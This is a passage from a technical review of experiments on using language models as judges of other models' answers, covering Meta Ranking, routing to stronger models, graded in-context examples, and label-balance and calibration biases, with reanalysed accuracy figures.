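The questions came from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and CMMLU in Chinese. Liu and colleagues used eight English subjects, including abstract algebra, prehistory and accounting, and five Chinese ones, including actuarial science and traditional medicine. LLaMA-2 and OpenChat-3.5 answered the English questions, and ChatGLM-2 and Yi answered the Chinese ones. The labelled answers for each model were its own answers to the five practice questions in each subject.

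In the main alternative, the researchers put examples from the practice questions in a single prompt and asked a model directly whether the answer was correct. They shuffled the examples to reduce the effect of their order. The table gives each method's precision, which is the share of the answers it rejected that were wrong.

| Judge and method | LLaMA-2 (English) | OpenChat-3.5 (English) | ChatGLM-2 (Chinese) | Yi (Chinese) |
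|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5, asked directly | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, asked directly | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Phi-2, Meta Ranking | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, Meta Ranking | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

On LLaMA-2's answers, Phi-2 with Meta Ranking did better than GPT-3.5-turbo asked directly and almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo with Meta Ranking. Of the models asked directly, only GPT-4-turbo did better than Phi-2, with 0.89. On Yi's answers, Phi-2 was 21 points behind GPT-3.5-turbo, perhaps because Phi-2 is weak in Chinese.

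How the judge received the examples seems to have mattered a great deal. Phi-2 had a precision of 0.38 on LLaMA-2's answers when it judged them directly with all the examples in its prompt, half of what it achieved when it compared each answer with the examples one at a time. Judges with better exam results also made better direct judgments, whereas most of the judges did similarly well with Meta Ranking. JudgeLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to compare answers to the same question, was an exception. It reached only 0.28 with Meta Ranking, so its training did not carry over to comparing answers to different questions.

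Separate comparisons take more computation than a single prompt, because five comparisons contain ten questions with their answers, whereas one prompt with five examples contains six. However, the method needs few labels, since using one labelled answer instead of five lowered precision only slightly. With a single labelled answer, the target answer fails if it loses to a correct answer or doesn't beat an incorrect one, so a tie counts as a pass only if the labelled answer is correct.

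### What the precision scores mean

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the generator was wrong. Liu and colleagues give random choice a score of 0.50 for all four generators. But in their routing experiment, LLaMA-2 answered 34.4% of the English questions correctly. If the error-detection test used the same questions, about 66% of its answers were wrong, and a judge that rejected answers at random, or rejected all, would have a precision of about 0.66. Phi-2's 0.77 would then be 11 points better than chance instead of 27, and GPT-3.5-turbo's 0.59 would be worse than chance.

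An appendix gives F1 scores to show that Meta Ranking doesn't simply reject most answers. The F1 score combines precision P with recall R, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Phi-2's F1 score of 0.72 doesn't resolve the worry by itself, because a judge that rejected every answer would score 0.79. But recall can be calculated from precision and F1, and adding the 66% error rate gives the number of correct answers the judge accepted. The next table lists these results for several judges, calculated by matching each bar in the precision chart with its counterpart in the F1 chart.

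| Judge and method | Precision | F1 | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, asked directly | 0.89 | 0.85 | 81% | 81% | 0.81 |
| Phi-2, Meta Ranking | 0.77 | 0.72 | 68% | 61% | 0.65 |
| OpenChat-3.5, Meta Ranking | 0.70 | 0.67 | 64% | 47% | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-2, Meta Ranking | 0.67 | 0.66 | 65% | 39% | 0.52 |
| ChatGLM-2, Meta Ranking | 0.66 | 0.65 | 64% | 37% | 0.51 |
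| GPT-3.5-turbo, asked directly | 0.59 | 0.66 | 75% | 1% | 0.38 |

Phi-2 therefore rejected about 58% of the answers rather than all of them, and its judgements were better than guessing, though much worse than GPT-4-turbo's. LLaMA-2 and ChatGLM-2 were close to guessing, so Meta Ranking did not make every weak model a useful judge.

The last row is hard to believe, because a judge that accepted 1% of the correct answers and 25% of the wrong ones would be far worse than chance, and GPT-3.5-turbo could answer 53% of the questions correctly itself. Other pairs of scores are impossible. Phi-2, asked directly, has a precision of 0.38 and an F1 score of 0.67, but F1 can't exceed 0.55 with that precision, whatever share of the answers is wrong. JudgeLM's precision of 0.28 and F1 score of 0.40 would require it to reject about 164 answers for every 100 it judged.

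Either some of the scores are wrong or the paper calculated them in an unusual way that it doesn't explain. This affects the paper's main comparison most. Phi-2's result with Meta Ranking is consistent with the error rate, but its result with the examples in one prompt isn't, so the gap between 0.38 and 0.77 is weak evidence that comparing answers one at a time works better. AUROC values would have helped, as they don't depend on the error rate. Liu and colleagues considered AUROC inapplicable because the method has a fixed threshold of zero, but they could have calculated it by varying the threshold, since the total of five votes can range from −5 to 5.

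Treating 0.50 as chance can also make the method look worse than it is. In a test on Japanese questions, OpenChat-3.5 was right 74% of the time, so random rejections would have a precision of 0.26. Phi-2's precision was higher, at 0.34, although Liu and colleagues describe this as failing to beat random selection. Its F1 score was 0.51, and the two scores imply that it rejected nearly all of the wrong answers and about two thirds of the correct ones. After fine-tuning on comparisons of this kind, Phi-2 reached a precision of 0.55 and an F1 score of 0.63, which imply that it rejected about 74% of the wrong answers and about a fifth of the correct ones. Similarly, Phi-2's precision of 0.52 on Yi's answers could be better than chance if Yi got most questions right.

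### Deciding when to ask a stronger model

A judge that is right only part of the time can still save money. Liu and colleagues had LLaMA-2 answer each English question first, then used Phi-2 to decide whether to keep the answer or send the question to GPT-3.5-turbo. They compared this with two systems that relied on training. ASPIRE trains the first model to estimate its own uncertainty, and Confucius, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained to indicate when it can't answer a question.

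| System | Accuracy | GPT-3.5-turbo tokens used | Accuracy of random routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 alone | 34.4% | 0 | |
| Confucius, then GPT-3.5-turbo | 36.1% | 12% | 36.3% |
| ASPIRE, then GPT-3.5-turbo | 42.3% | 25% | 39.0% |
| LLaMA-2 with Meta Ranking, then GPT-3.5-turbo | 48.8% | 38% | 41.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo alone | 52.9% | 100% | |

The last column gives the calculated score for sending randomly chosen questions to GPT-3.5-turbo, with the share of questions equal to the share of tokens. Meta Ranking beats this random routing by about 7 points and achieves 78% of the possible improvement using 38% of the tokens. Confucius does no better than random routing.

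Meta Ranking's advantage may be smaller, because questions differ in length. The precision and F1 scores imply that Phi-2 rejected 58% of LLaMA-2's answers, and sending a random 58% of the questions to GPT-3.5-turbo would give 45.1% accuracy. In that case, the judge added just under 4 points. Either way, exam accuracy is better evidence that Phi-2 could pick out wrong answers than the precision scores are, because it is easy to measure and interpret. The token count covers only GPT-3.5-turbo, not Phi-2's five comparisons per question, which run on a local machine.

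A mark of correct or incorrect is an imperfect label for routing, because sending a question to the stronger model wastes money if both models would get it wrong. Liu and colleagues tested a variant that labels each practice question by comparing the weaker and stronger models' results on it. This variant uses the stronger model's outputs only to make the labels, and the small judge still reads the weaker model's answers. Across reasoning and translation tasks in both languages, both kinds of label gave the largest improvements over the weaker models while using less than half of the tokens. The variant also consistently beat random routing.

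In the translation tasks, a specialised model that estimates translation quality made the comparisons, so those results aren't evidence about a prompted judge. In a test on translating Python functions into Java, the label was the share of example inputs for which the translated function gave the same output as the original. OpenChat-3.5 alone got 39.2% of the functions right at the first attempt, and GPT-3.5-turbo alone got 52.1%. Together they reached 53.2% with 56% of the tokens. The combination can outperform the stronger model because OpenChat-3.5 solves some problems that GPT-3.5-turbo doesn't.

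Liu and colleagues point out that routing makes sense only if the judge is worse at the task than the model that answers first. Otherwise the judge should answer the questions itself. This is a reason to report the judge's own accuracy on the same questions, which also shows whether a small judge is the weaker model.

They also used Meta Ranking to filter training data. After each round of training, the model answered a small set of questions from the training data, and the method dropped training samples that compared badly with those answers. Filtering reduced the training text by about a third. Phi-2 scored 4.70 on MT-Bench, a test of chat ability, after training on the filtered data, and 4.42 after training on all 52,000 samples. These scores measure the trained model, so they are at best indirect evidence that the judge's verdicts were right.

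### Replication and related methods

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current small models are much better at exam questions. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a small judge would do with Meta Ranking today, although the voting formula works the same way with any judge.

Nobody appears to have published a replication, and the official code repository on GitHub (THUNLP-MT, 2024) would not help much with one. It contains about 4 kilobytes, and as of May 2025 its last update was 40 seconds after its creation. Without the individual verdicts, other researchers can't resolve the impossible F1 scores or find out how often Phi-2 called two answers equal. They would have to rerun the experiment, ideally with newer models and with the marks swapped between subjects.

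Later work supports the idea that comparisons are easier for a model than absolute judgments. *Language Models Prefer What They Know* (2025) asks a model which of two questions it is more confident about answering correctly. It then combines many such choices into a score for each question, using Elo ratings, which come from chess, or the similar Bradley–Terry model. In the Bradley–Terry model, each question has a strength, and the chance that the model prefers question i to question j is

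exp(bᵢ) ÷ (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ))

where bᵢ and bⱼ are the two strengths. For five language models, these scores were better estimates of confidence than the ones the models gave when asked about each question separately. The evidence is indirect, because the models assessed their own answers and saw no labelled ones. The scores also depend only on differences between strengths, so they rank the questions without showing where correct answers end and incorrect ones begin. Labelled answers could supply that threshold, which is most of what the marks do in Meta Ranking.

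*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) compares each answer with the answers of a weak, a medium and a strong model. Unlike in Meta Ranking, all the answers are to the same question, and the judge picks the one more likely to have the correct final answer. The three comparison answers are not labelled as correct or incorrect, so this paper is also indirect evidence, but its procedure addresses a problem that Meta Ranking does not solve.

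Adding up votes makes the order of the labelled answers irrelevant, but the order within each pair can still matter. If a judge always preferred whichever answer came first, and the target always came first, the target would win all five comparisons and pass. With the target always second, it would lose all five and fail. The 2026 method therefore makes every comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and calculates

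(w + 0.5t) ÷ 2

where w is the number of wins and t the number of ties. A judge that always chose the first answer would give every target a neutral 0.5. Adding the same step to Meta Ranking would double the number of comparisons from five to ten per target.

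## Experiments with graded answers placed in the judge's prompt

In the experiments below, unlike in Meta Ranking, the judge's prompt contains both the answers and their grades. None of these experiments combines a weaker judge with both a stronger model's answers to other questions and marks from an answer key. In some, the judge had assigned the grades itself, and in others, the graded answers were to the same question it had to judge. These differences explain much of the variation in the results.

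### Examples that make verdicts more consistent

A judge that compares two answers often favours whichever comes first. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested whether three examples in the prompt would reduce this bias. The examples were one win for the first answer, one win for the second and one tie. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, an open chat model, wrote the example answers, and GPT-4 wrote the verdicts. The judges then compared pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 wrote to the same 80 questions. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and its verdict counted as consistent if the order made no difference.

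| Judge | Examples | Consistent | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 0 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude-v1 | 3 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

The GPT-3.5 result is close to direct evidence, because a weaker judge read a stronger model's verdicts, although weaker models wrote the answers. The examples raised GPT-4's consistency by 12.5 points, but its agreement with humans stayed about the same. The researchers compared few-shot verdicts with human ones only for GPT-4, so it is unknown whether GPT-3.5 became more accurate.

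Consistency is also a weak measure here because two answers from the same model are often about equally good, and a judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent. One of the three examples was a tie, which may have encouraged the judge to call ties.

A judge that prefers one position picks the answer in the other position only if it seems better by some margin. The examples changed this margin in all three judges and overcorrected GPT-3.5, which had favoured the first answer far more often than the second and afterwards favoured the second more often. The researchers kept the zero-shot prompt as their default because the examples made each call four times as expensive and might have introduced new biases.

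*Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used far more examples. LLaMA3-70B solved GSM8K problems, and GPT-4o rated each solution from 1 to 10 and gave a written reason. Without examples, GPT-4o changed nearly half of its ratings when it rated the same solutions again. The researchers then put up to 128 rated solutions to training problems in GPT-4o's prompt and had it rate solutions to 200 test problems. Two rounds of ratings agreed more often as the number of examples grew.

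A judge can give the same rating in two rounds and be wrong both times. Suppose it rates the incorrect tank answer 9 in one round and 3 in the next. If examples lead it to give a 9 both times, it has become more consistent but no longer gives the low rating the answer deserved. Song and colleagues argue that fully accurate ratings are hard to get, so consistent ones are enough. But GSM8K has an answer key, so they could have checked whether correct solutions got higher ratings than incorrect ones.

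The researchers instead measured quality by asking GPT-4o to choose between the reasons it had written with and without examples. It preferred the ones written with examples, even after the researchers averaged over both orders and swapped the letters A and B that labelled the options. But GPT-4o was still judging its own work, and if it overlooks a wrong subtraction when it rates a solution, it can overlook the same mistake when it compares two explanations of the rating. The paper's limitations section also reports that with 256 and 512 examples, consistency stopped improving while GPT-4o's preference for the reasons written with examples kept growing.

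A second version of the prompt contained many solutions without ratings and only a few with them. The judge's consistency depended on the number of rated solutions and hardly at all on the number of unrated ones, so the ratings and reasons were what made it more consistent. However, this is indirect evidence about a weak judge, because the judge, GPT-4o, had written the ratings itself and was stronger than the model whose solutions it graded.

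### One scored answer as an anchor

Lail and Markham, who work at the evaluation company Composo AI, did check verdicts against known right answers. They used 1,753 queries from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives four responses to each query, one of them correct. The judge scores each response separately from 1 to 10, and it succeeds only if the correct response gets the highest score outright. In the anchored versions, the prompt also contains an answer to another query with the score GPT-5.4 gave it. These are GPT-5.4's own results as a judge:

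| Scored answer in the prompt | Accuracy with one score | Accuracy with the average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good answer, same category | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad answer, same category | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One good and one bad | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With a single score, every anchor came with a small gain. The largest gain, 2.1 points with a bad answer, is no bigger than the baseline's margin of error. Lail and Markham suggest that it may be easier for a judge to distinguish a response from a bad anchor than to match it to a good one, but the two anchors differ by only 1.4 points. The gains disappeared when eight scores were averaged.

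A change of threshold alone can't explain a gain on this test. If an anchor made the judge one point harsher on everything, the same one of the four responses would still win. But the gain doesn't have to mean that the judge discriminates better. Without an anchor, 20.4% of the queries ended in a tie, which counts as an error, so ties made up most of the 28.3% that GPT-5.4 got wrong. An anchor could break some ties by getting the judge to use more of the scale, or it could make single scores less erratic. Averaging does both and cut ties to 4.5%, which would explain why adding anchors to it brought no further gain. Lail and Markham likewise describe the techniques that worked as reducing noise, without giving the judge any new ability.

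A plain instruction worked better than an anchor. The researchers added one sentence to the prompt for each category. The one for mathematics told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. These instructions raised GPT-5.4's overall accuracy to 74.7% with one score and 83.6% with eight. On the 183 mathematics queries, its accuracy with one score rose from 61.2% to 73.2% with the instruction, and to between 65.6% and 68.0% with the anchors, the best of which came from another category. The instructions were less reliable for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose accuracy improved overall but fell on mathematics from 75.3% to 68.1% with one score and from 89.0% to 75.3% with eight.

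Lail and Markham did little testing of the smaller judges, which matter most for this method. They report anchored results for GPT-5.4 mini only with eight scores averaged, and none for the still smaller GPT-5.4 nano. The full-size GPT-5.4 scored the anchors, so the mini test comes close to having a weaker judge read a stronger model's grade. Mini reached 79.0% with a bad anchor and 79.2% without one. When the prompt already contained the extra instruction, mini dropped from 81.5% to 79.2% when the anchor was added. The full-size model dropped from 83.6% to 82.6%, which is within the margin of error.

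An anchor might still help a small judge that gives only one score. Single scores from mini and nano were right 64.8% and 52.3% of the time, so they had the most noise to remove. But averaging is a strong alternative, as eight scores raised mini to 79.2% and nano to 71.4%. Nano's result was about the same as that of one score from the full-size model, at 0.4 times the cost. In all three sizes, most of the gain came from the first three scores. The best result, 85.8%, came from a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with the extra instruction and eight scores.

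The researchers also tried sending responses to the full-size model when mini's eight scores varied a lot. The spread of scores predicted mini's errors only weakly, with an AUROC of 0.60. One version of this routing reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the baseline cost, while mini's averaged scores alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times.

### Graded answers to the same question

A system can also retrieve the graded cases most similar to each target and use them as examples. Matching on topic alone may not help much, since unrelated anchors worked about as well as similar ones, and in Zhan and colleagues' medical experiment, examples from random patients worked about as well as those from similar patients.

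The closest possible match is a graded answer to the same question. If the prompt about the tank contained another model's answer, 200 − 48 = 152, marked "correct", the judge would only have to compare two numbers. Such an example serves largely as a reference answer, so it can help the judge tell correct answers from incorrect ones in a way that the egg and ticket examples cannot.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao et al., 2025) tests FaithJudge, a method in which a judge decides whether a summary contains claims that the article doesn't support. The judge's prompt includes nine other summaries of the same article, in which human annotators have marked the unsupported passages. Ten models wrote the summaries, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so small judges read labelled outputs from stronger models. This is nearly direct evidence on using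 a stronger model's labelled outputs as examples, except that the examples summarize the same article as the summary being judged, and the labels come from humans.

The test set has 203 faithful summaries and 396 with unsupported claims. The paper reports balanced accuracy and the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of summary. The judge's error rates can be calculated from these two figures and the counts, and the table gives the results. In the table, accepting a summary means calling it faithful. For each judge, the zero-shot figures come from the prompt with the best balanced accuracy.

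| Judge | Examples | Balanced accuracy | True positive rate | True negative rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0 | 57.9% | 78% | 38% | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 9 | 71.9% | 88% | 56% | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 60.9% | 93% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9 | 60.8% | 32–48% | 74–90% | 0.6–0.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 66.6% | 92% | 41% | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9 | 77.5% | 69% | 86% | 1.6 |
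| o3-mini-high | 0 | 68.8% | 94% | 44% | 1.4 |
| o3-mini-high | 9 | 84.0% | 87% | 81% | 2.0 |

The graded answers affected the two small judges differently. Llama-3.1-8B went from accepting almost everything to rejecting most summaries, including more than half of the faithful ones, so its threshold moved but its discrimination did not improve. Qwen-2.5-7B accepted more of the faithful summaries and rejected more of the faulty ones, so its discrimination improved while its threshold hardly moved. With only two small models, it's hard to say which effect is more typical.

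The larger judges became both stricter and better at telling the summaries apart. For o3-mini-high, moving the threshold alone could have raised balanced accuracy to about 75%, which would account for less than half of its gain, if its underlying scores fit the bell curves of signal detection theory. Tamber and colleagues also varied the number of examples and found the same pattern. With more examples, the judge caught many more faulty summaries and accepted slightly fewer faithful ones.

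Some of this improvement may not come from the examples, because the FaithJudge prompt also differs from the zero-shot prompts in other ways. The gain may also depend on having annotated summaries of the same article. If several models have already made the same false claim about an article, and annotators have marked that claim, the judge can look for it in the next summary. This is useful for ranking new models on a fixed set of articles, which is what FaithJudge was built for, but it does not help with an article that nobody has annotated.

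Privacy is harder to judge, because people disagree about what counts as a leak. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent has to write a message or take another action using someone's emails, calendar and other personal data. The dataset has two responses to each task, both from models with at least 120 billion parameters. Annotators marked whether each response leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained their choices. Four judges then assessed responses with and without these annotations. In the main comparison, the judge sees the annotations for the other response to the same task, so it again gets help with the specific question it is judging.

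The outcome measure is agreement with the researchers' own labels, as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases where the judge and the label agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Leaks, no annotations | Leaks, other response annotated | Omissions, no annotations | Omissions, other response annotated |
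|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

All four judges got better at recognising leaks, but only the two larger ones got better at recognising omissions. The sample was only 30 tasks and 60 responses. If chance agreement is about 50%, changing one verdict moves kappa by about 0.03, so the average gain on leaks is roughly three more correct verdicts out of 60. Kappa also can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it can rise when a judge merely starts to report leaks about as often as the labels do. Averages were higher in a third condition, at 0.59 and 0.47, but there the judge also saw the annotations for the response it was grading.

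The annotations had a larger effect on agreement between the judges. On new responses from 12 model runs, average kappa between pairs of judges rose from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions. As with GPT-4o's repeated ratings, higher agreement doesn't show that the verdicts became more accurate, because judges given the same annotations can agree by following them even where they are wrong.

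PrivacyAlign also tests small judges, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but only in a training experiment. Each judge compared pairs of responses from a model that began training as an identical copy of the judge, and the training rewarded the responses the judge preferred. Without annotations in the prompt, the judges predicted the annotators' preference (one response, the other, or a tie) only 43% to 52% of the time, and training on such verdicts made the model worse. When the prompt included annotations of two responses to the same task, training raised the share of responses with neither a leak nor an omission from 18.9% to 27.3% for Qwen3-4B, from 13.3% to 28.1% for Qwen3-8B, and from 19.1% to 32.6% for Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

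The annotations must have made the small judges' verdicts more useful, but it is unclear by how much, because training results are a poor guide to a judge's accuracy. The researchers also fine-tuned the same small models as judges, and the fine-tuned judges predicted the annotators' preference 77% to 83% of the time. Yet training with the fine-tuned judges produced fewer clean responses than training with the judges that had annotations in their prompts, probably because the fine-tuning had left out the labels for omissions. The prompts also included the annotators' explanations, which may have helped more than the marks.

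### Small gains and losses

Examples can help small judges in other settings too. In *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026), 20 examples raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.412 to 0.443 and GPT-5-nano's from 0.487 to 0.515. The larger GPT-4o gained slightly more, from 0.483 to 0.523. Because each judge has only one overall score, we can't tell whether its threshold or its discrimination changed.

Longer prompts with examples can also lower accuracy, and the error counts in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's experiment show how. This evidence is indirect because their judges had the correct answer in the prompt. The counts below are calculated from the paper's totals and the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances.

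| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrongful acceptances | Wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96.6% | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 283 | 103 |
| Long, with examples | 96.0% | 249 | 226 |

The short prompt prevented 47 wrongful acceptances but added 27 wrongful rejections, a small net gain. The long prompt prevented another 34 wrongful acceptances but added another 123 wrongful rejections. The judge's threshold for accepting an answer seems to have risen by a useful amount with the short prompt and too far with the long one.

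Examples can also fail because they come from someone with a different standard. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), four large models predicted which of two chatbot responses a particular person would prefer, or whether they would be neutral. The prompts contained one to eight of the earlier judgments, sometimes with the person's explanations or a record of their clicks. The results are indirect evidence about correctness, because the right verdict depends on the person.

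| Examples in the prompt | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| From the same person | 47.7% | 51.5% |
| From other people | 45.0% | 47.1% |

The zero-shot figures cover a slightly larger set of items, but other people's judgments clearly gave no benefit, even though they showed the same task in the same format. Examples helped only when their labels followed the standard the judge had to apply. A single example from the right person wasn't enough. Accuracy averaged 44.4% and 49.1%, slightly below the zero-shot results, and levelled off at around 50% and 52% with four to eight examples. Explanations raised the averages further, from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness, while click records lowered them. He and colleagues drew only one random set of examples for each person and condition, so chance may account for some of the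 smaller differences.

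## Experiments that vary the labels: balance, order, errors and conflict with the judge's beliefs

A judge that accepts more answers after reading examples may be reacting to the answers in those examples, to their labels or to the order of the examples. Researchers can separate these effects by changing only the labels or only the order. All the evidence is indirect, because either the examples didn't come from a stronger model or the models were classifying text rather than checking answers.

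### The share of examples marked correct

Ahmad and colleagues varied how many of a judge's four examples had the verdict "Yes". The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, assessed a 7-billion-parameter video model's answers to questions about short clips, 200 from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. Two people labelled the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on about 85% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled the rest. In the final labels, 56.5% of the NExT-QA answers and 63.5% of the MSVD-QA answers were accepted.

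| Dataset | Examples marked Yes | Judge accepts | Wrongful acceptances | Wrongful rejections | True positive rate | True negative rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 73% | 62% | 0.93 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 63% | 54% | 0.43 |
| NExT-QA | 2 of 4 | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 68% | 62% | 0.78 |
| NExT-QA | 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 94% | 24% | 0.84 |
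| MSVD-QA | 1 of 4 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 | 76% | 58% | 0.91 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 | 69% | 52% | 0.56 |
| MSVD-QA | 2 of 4 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 | 79% | 56% | 0.95 |
| MSVD-QA | 3 of 4 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 | 90% | 29% | 0.71 |

The last three columns are calculated from the paper's error counts. With three Yes examples, the judge accepted 86.0% of the NExT-QA answers, almost 30 percentage points more than the humans did. Its d′ stayed within the range of the other sets, so its threshold for accepting an answer moved but its discrimination didn't improve. With only one Yes example, the judge did not become stricter.

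Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leans towards Yes, so extra Yes examples would push it further while extra No examples would only cancel the lean. Their figures give this little support, since the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than the humans in three of the four balanced cases. They also didn't record the probabilities the judge assigned to "Yes" and "No", so the No examples may have shifted those probabilities without changing many verdicts. The one-sided jump may not be general. In *BiasICL* (2025), models that read medical images made more positive diagnoses as the share of positive examples rose, and the increase was mostly close to linear.

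The paper tests each skew with only one set of four examples. The set with three Yes verdicts also had two questions about the timing of events, while the other sets had one. Measured accuracy differed by only about 9 points between question types, so this difference is unlikely to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, but some other peculiarity of those four examples might. The paper also says that the video model received the examples and that they affected the format of its answers, but it reports identical answers to the 200 questions under every prompt and doesn't explain the apparent contradiction.

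With a single example, the judge's acceptance rate was 5 points higher on NExT-QA and 7 points higher on MSVD-QA when that example had a Yes verdict. However, there were only two sets of each kind, and results varied widely between sets. With the first set drawn, one example raised the video model's measured accuracy on NExT-QA by 16.1 points over the zero-shot prompt, but the average gain over five sets was 5.9 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. With four examples, the spread between sets was much smaller, at 4.2 points on NExT-QA and 2.1 on MSVD-QA, excluding the set with three Yes verdicts.

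A stronger model's answers are likely to produce the harmful skew because most of them are correct. If the model gets 75% of the questions right, four examples chosen at random will include three correct answers on average. If it gets 95% right, there is an 81% chance that all four will be correct, and a 66% chance that eight out of eight will be.

### When every example has the same mark

Examples that all carry one label can lower accuracy more than a three-to-one skew. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six models eight descriptions of animals, all labelled "cat", and then asked them to label descriptions of dogs. The models had 0.8 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning. With equal numbers of cat and dog labels, they got 51% to 86% of the dogs right, but with only cat labels they got at most 12% right. Three of the models also failed in this way on sentiment, temperature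 and size. A judge that behaved like this would accept nearly every answer after eight examples marked "correct".

Including one example with a different label greatly improved accuracy. Qwen3-8B got none of the dogs right when all eight examples were labelled cat, and 42% when seven were. In one test, a correctly labelled dog raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it was the last example, but had no effect when it was the first. Liu therefore recommends ending the prompt with an example whose label differs from the others. This may only replace one bias with another, because the test used only descriptions of dogs, so a model that repeated the last label would also have scored 100%.

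Today's small judges are usually instruction-tuned and use a chat format, which may partly protect them from the effects of uniform labels. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points with uniform labels when the prompt used its chat format. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better with uniform labels than with balanced ones in its chat format, so the protection is hard to predict. The task was much easier than checking a solution, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a judge.

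### Correcting the lean towards a label

The usual name for this tendency, majority-label bias, comes from *Calibrate Before Use*, which also described a recency bias that can be even stronger. After three positive film reviews followed by one negative review, a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The paper also found that GPT-3 tends to output words that were common in its training text. When sorting texts into 14 equally common categories, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". A judge could similarly output "correct" more often than "incorrect" because it is the more common word.

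The paper's remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias by replacing the new input with one that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model would then give both labels 50%. After one negative and one positive review, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. The correction is

q = softmax(W · p + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0.

Here p contains the probabilities of the labels for the real input, and p_cf contains their probabilities for the empty input, "N/A". The formula divides each label's probability in p by its probability in p_cf, and the label with the largest result becomes the verdict. Suppose GPT-3 gives a real review a 60% chance of being positive. Dividing gives 0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the verdict becomes negative. With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%, so it doesn't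 change how the model ranks the reviews.

Contextual calibration raised average accuracy by up to 30 points across the paper's tasks. It is less suitable for a judge, because "N/A" is a wrong answer to nearly every question. A good judge might give it a 5% chance of being correct. The method would treat that as a bias towards "incorrect" and lower the threshold to 5%, so the judge would accept almost everything.

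Later methods estimate the bias from more realistic text. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes one that uses random words from the task's own texts. It adds that this estimate, like the one from "N/A", can be inaccurate when the input has several sentences, as a worked solution does. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses a batch of real inputs without needing their labels, and reports better results than earlier methods on more than ten language tasks. But if most of the solutions in a batch are correct, removing a judge's lean towards "correct" would make the judge too strict.

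None of these corrections fully solves the problem of uniform labels. In Liu's experiment, contextual calibration left a 40-point gap between balanced and uniform labels on the animal task. Someone who already has labelled answers can use some of them to set the threshold, as Zhan and colleagues did, instead of guessing at the bias.

### The order of the examples

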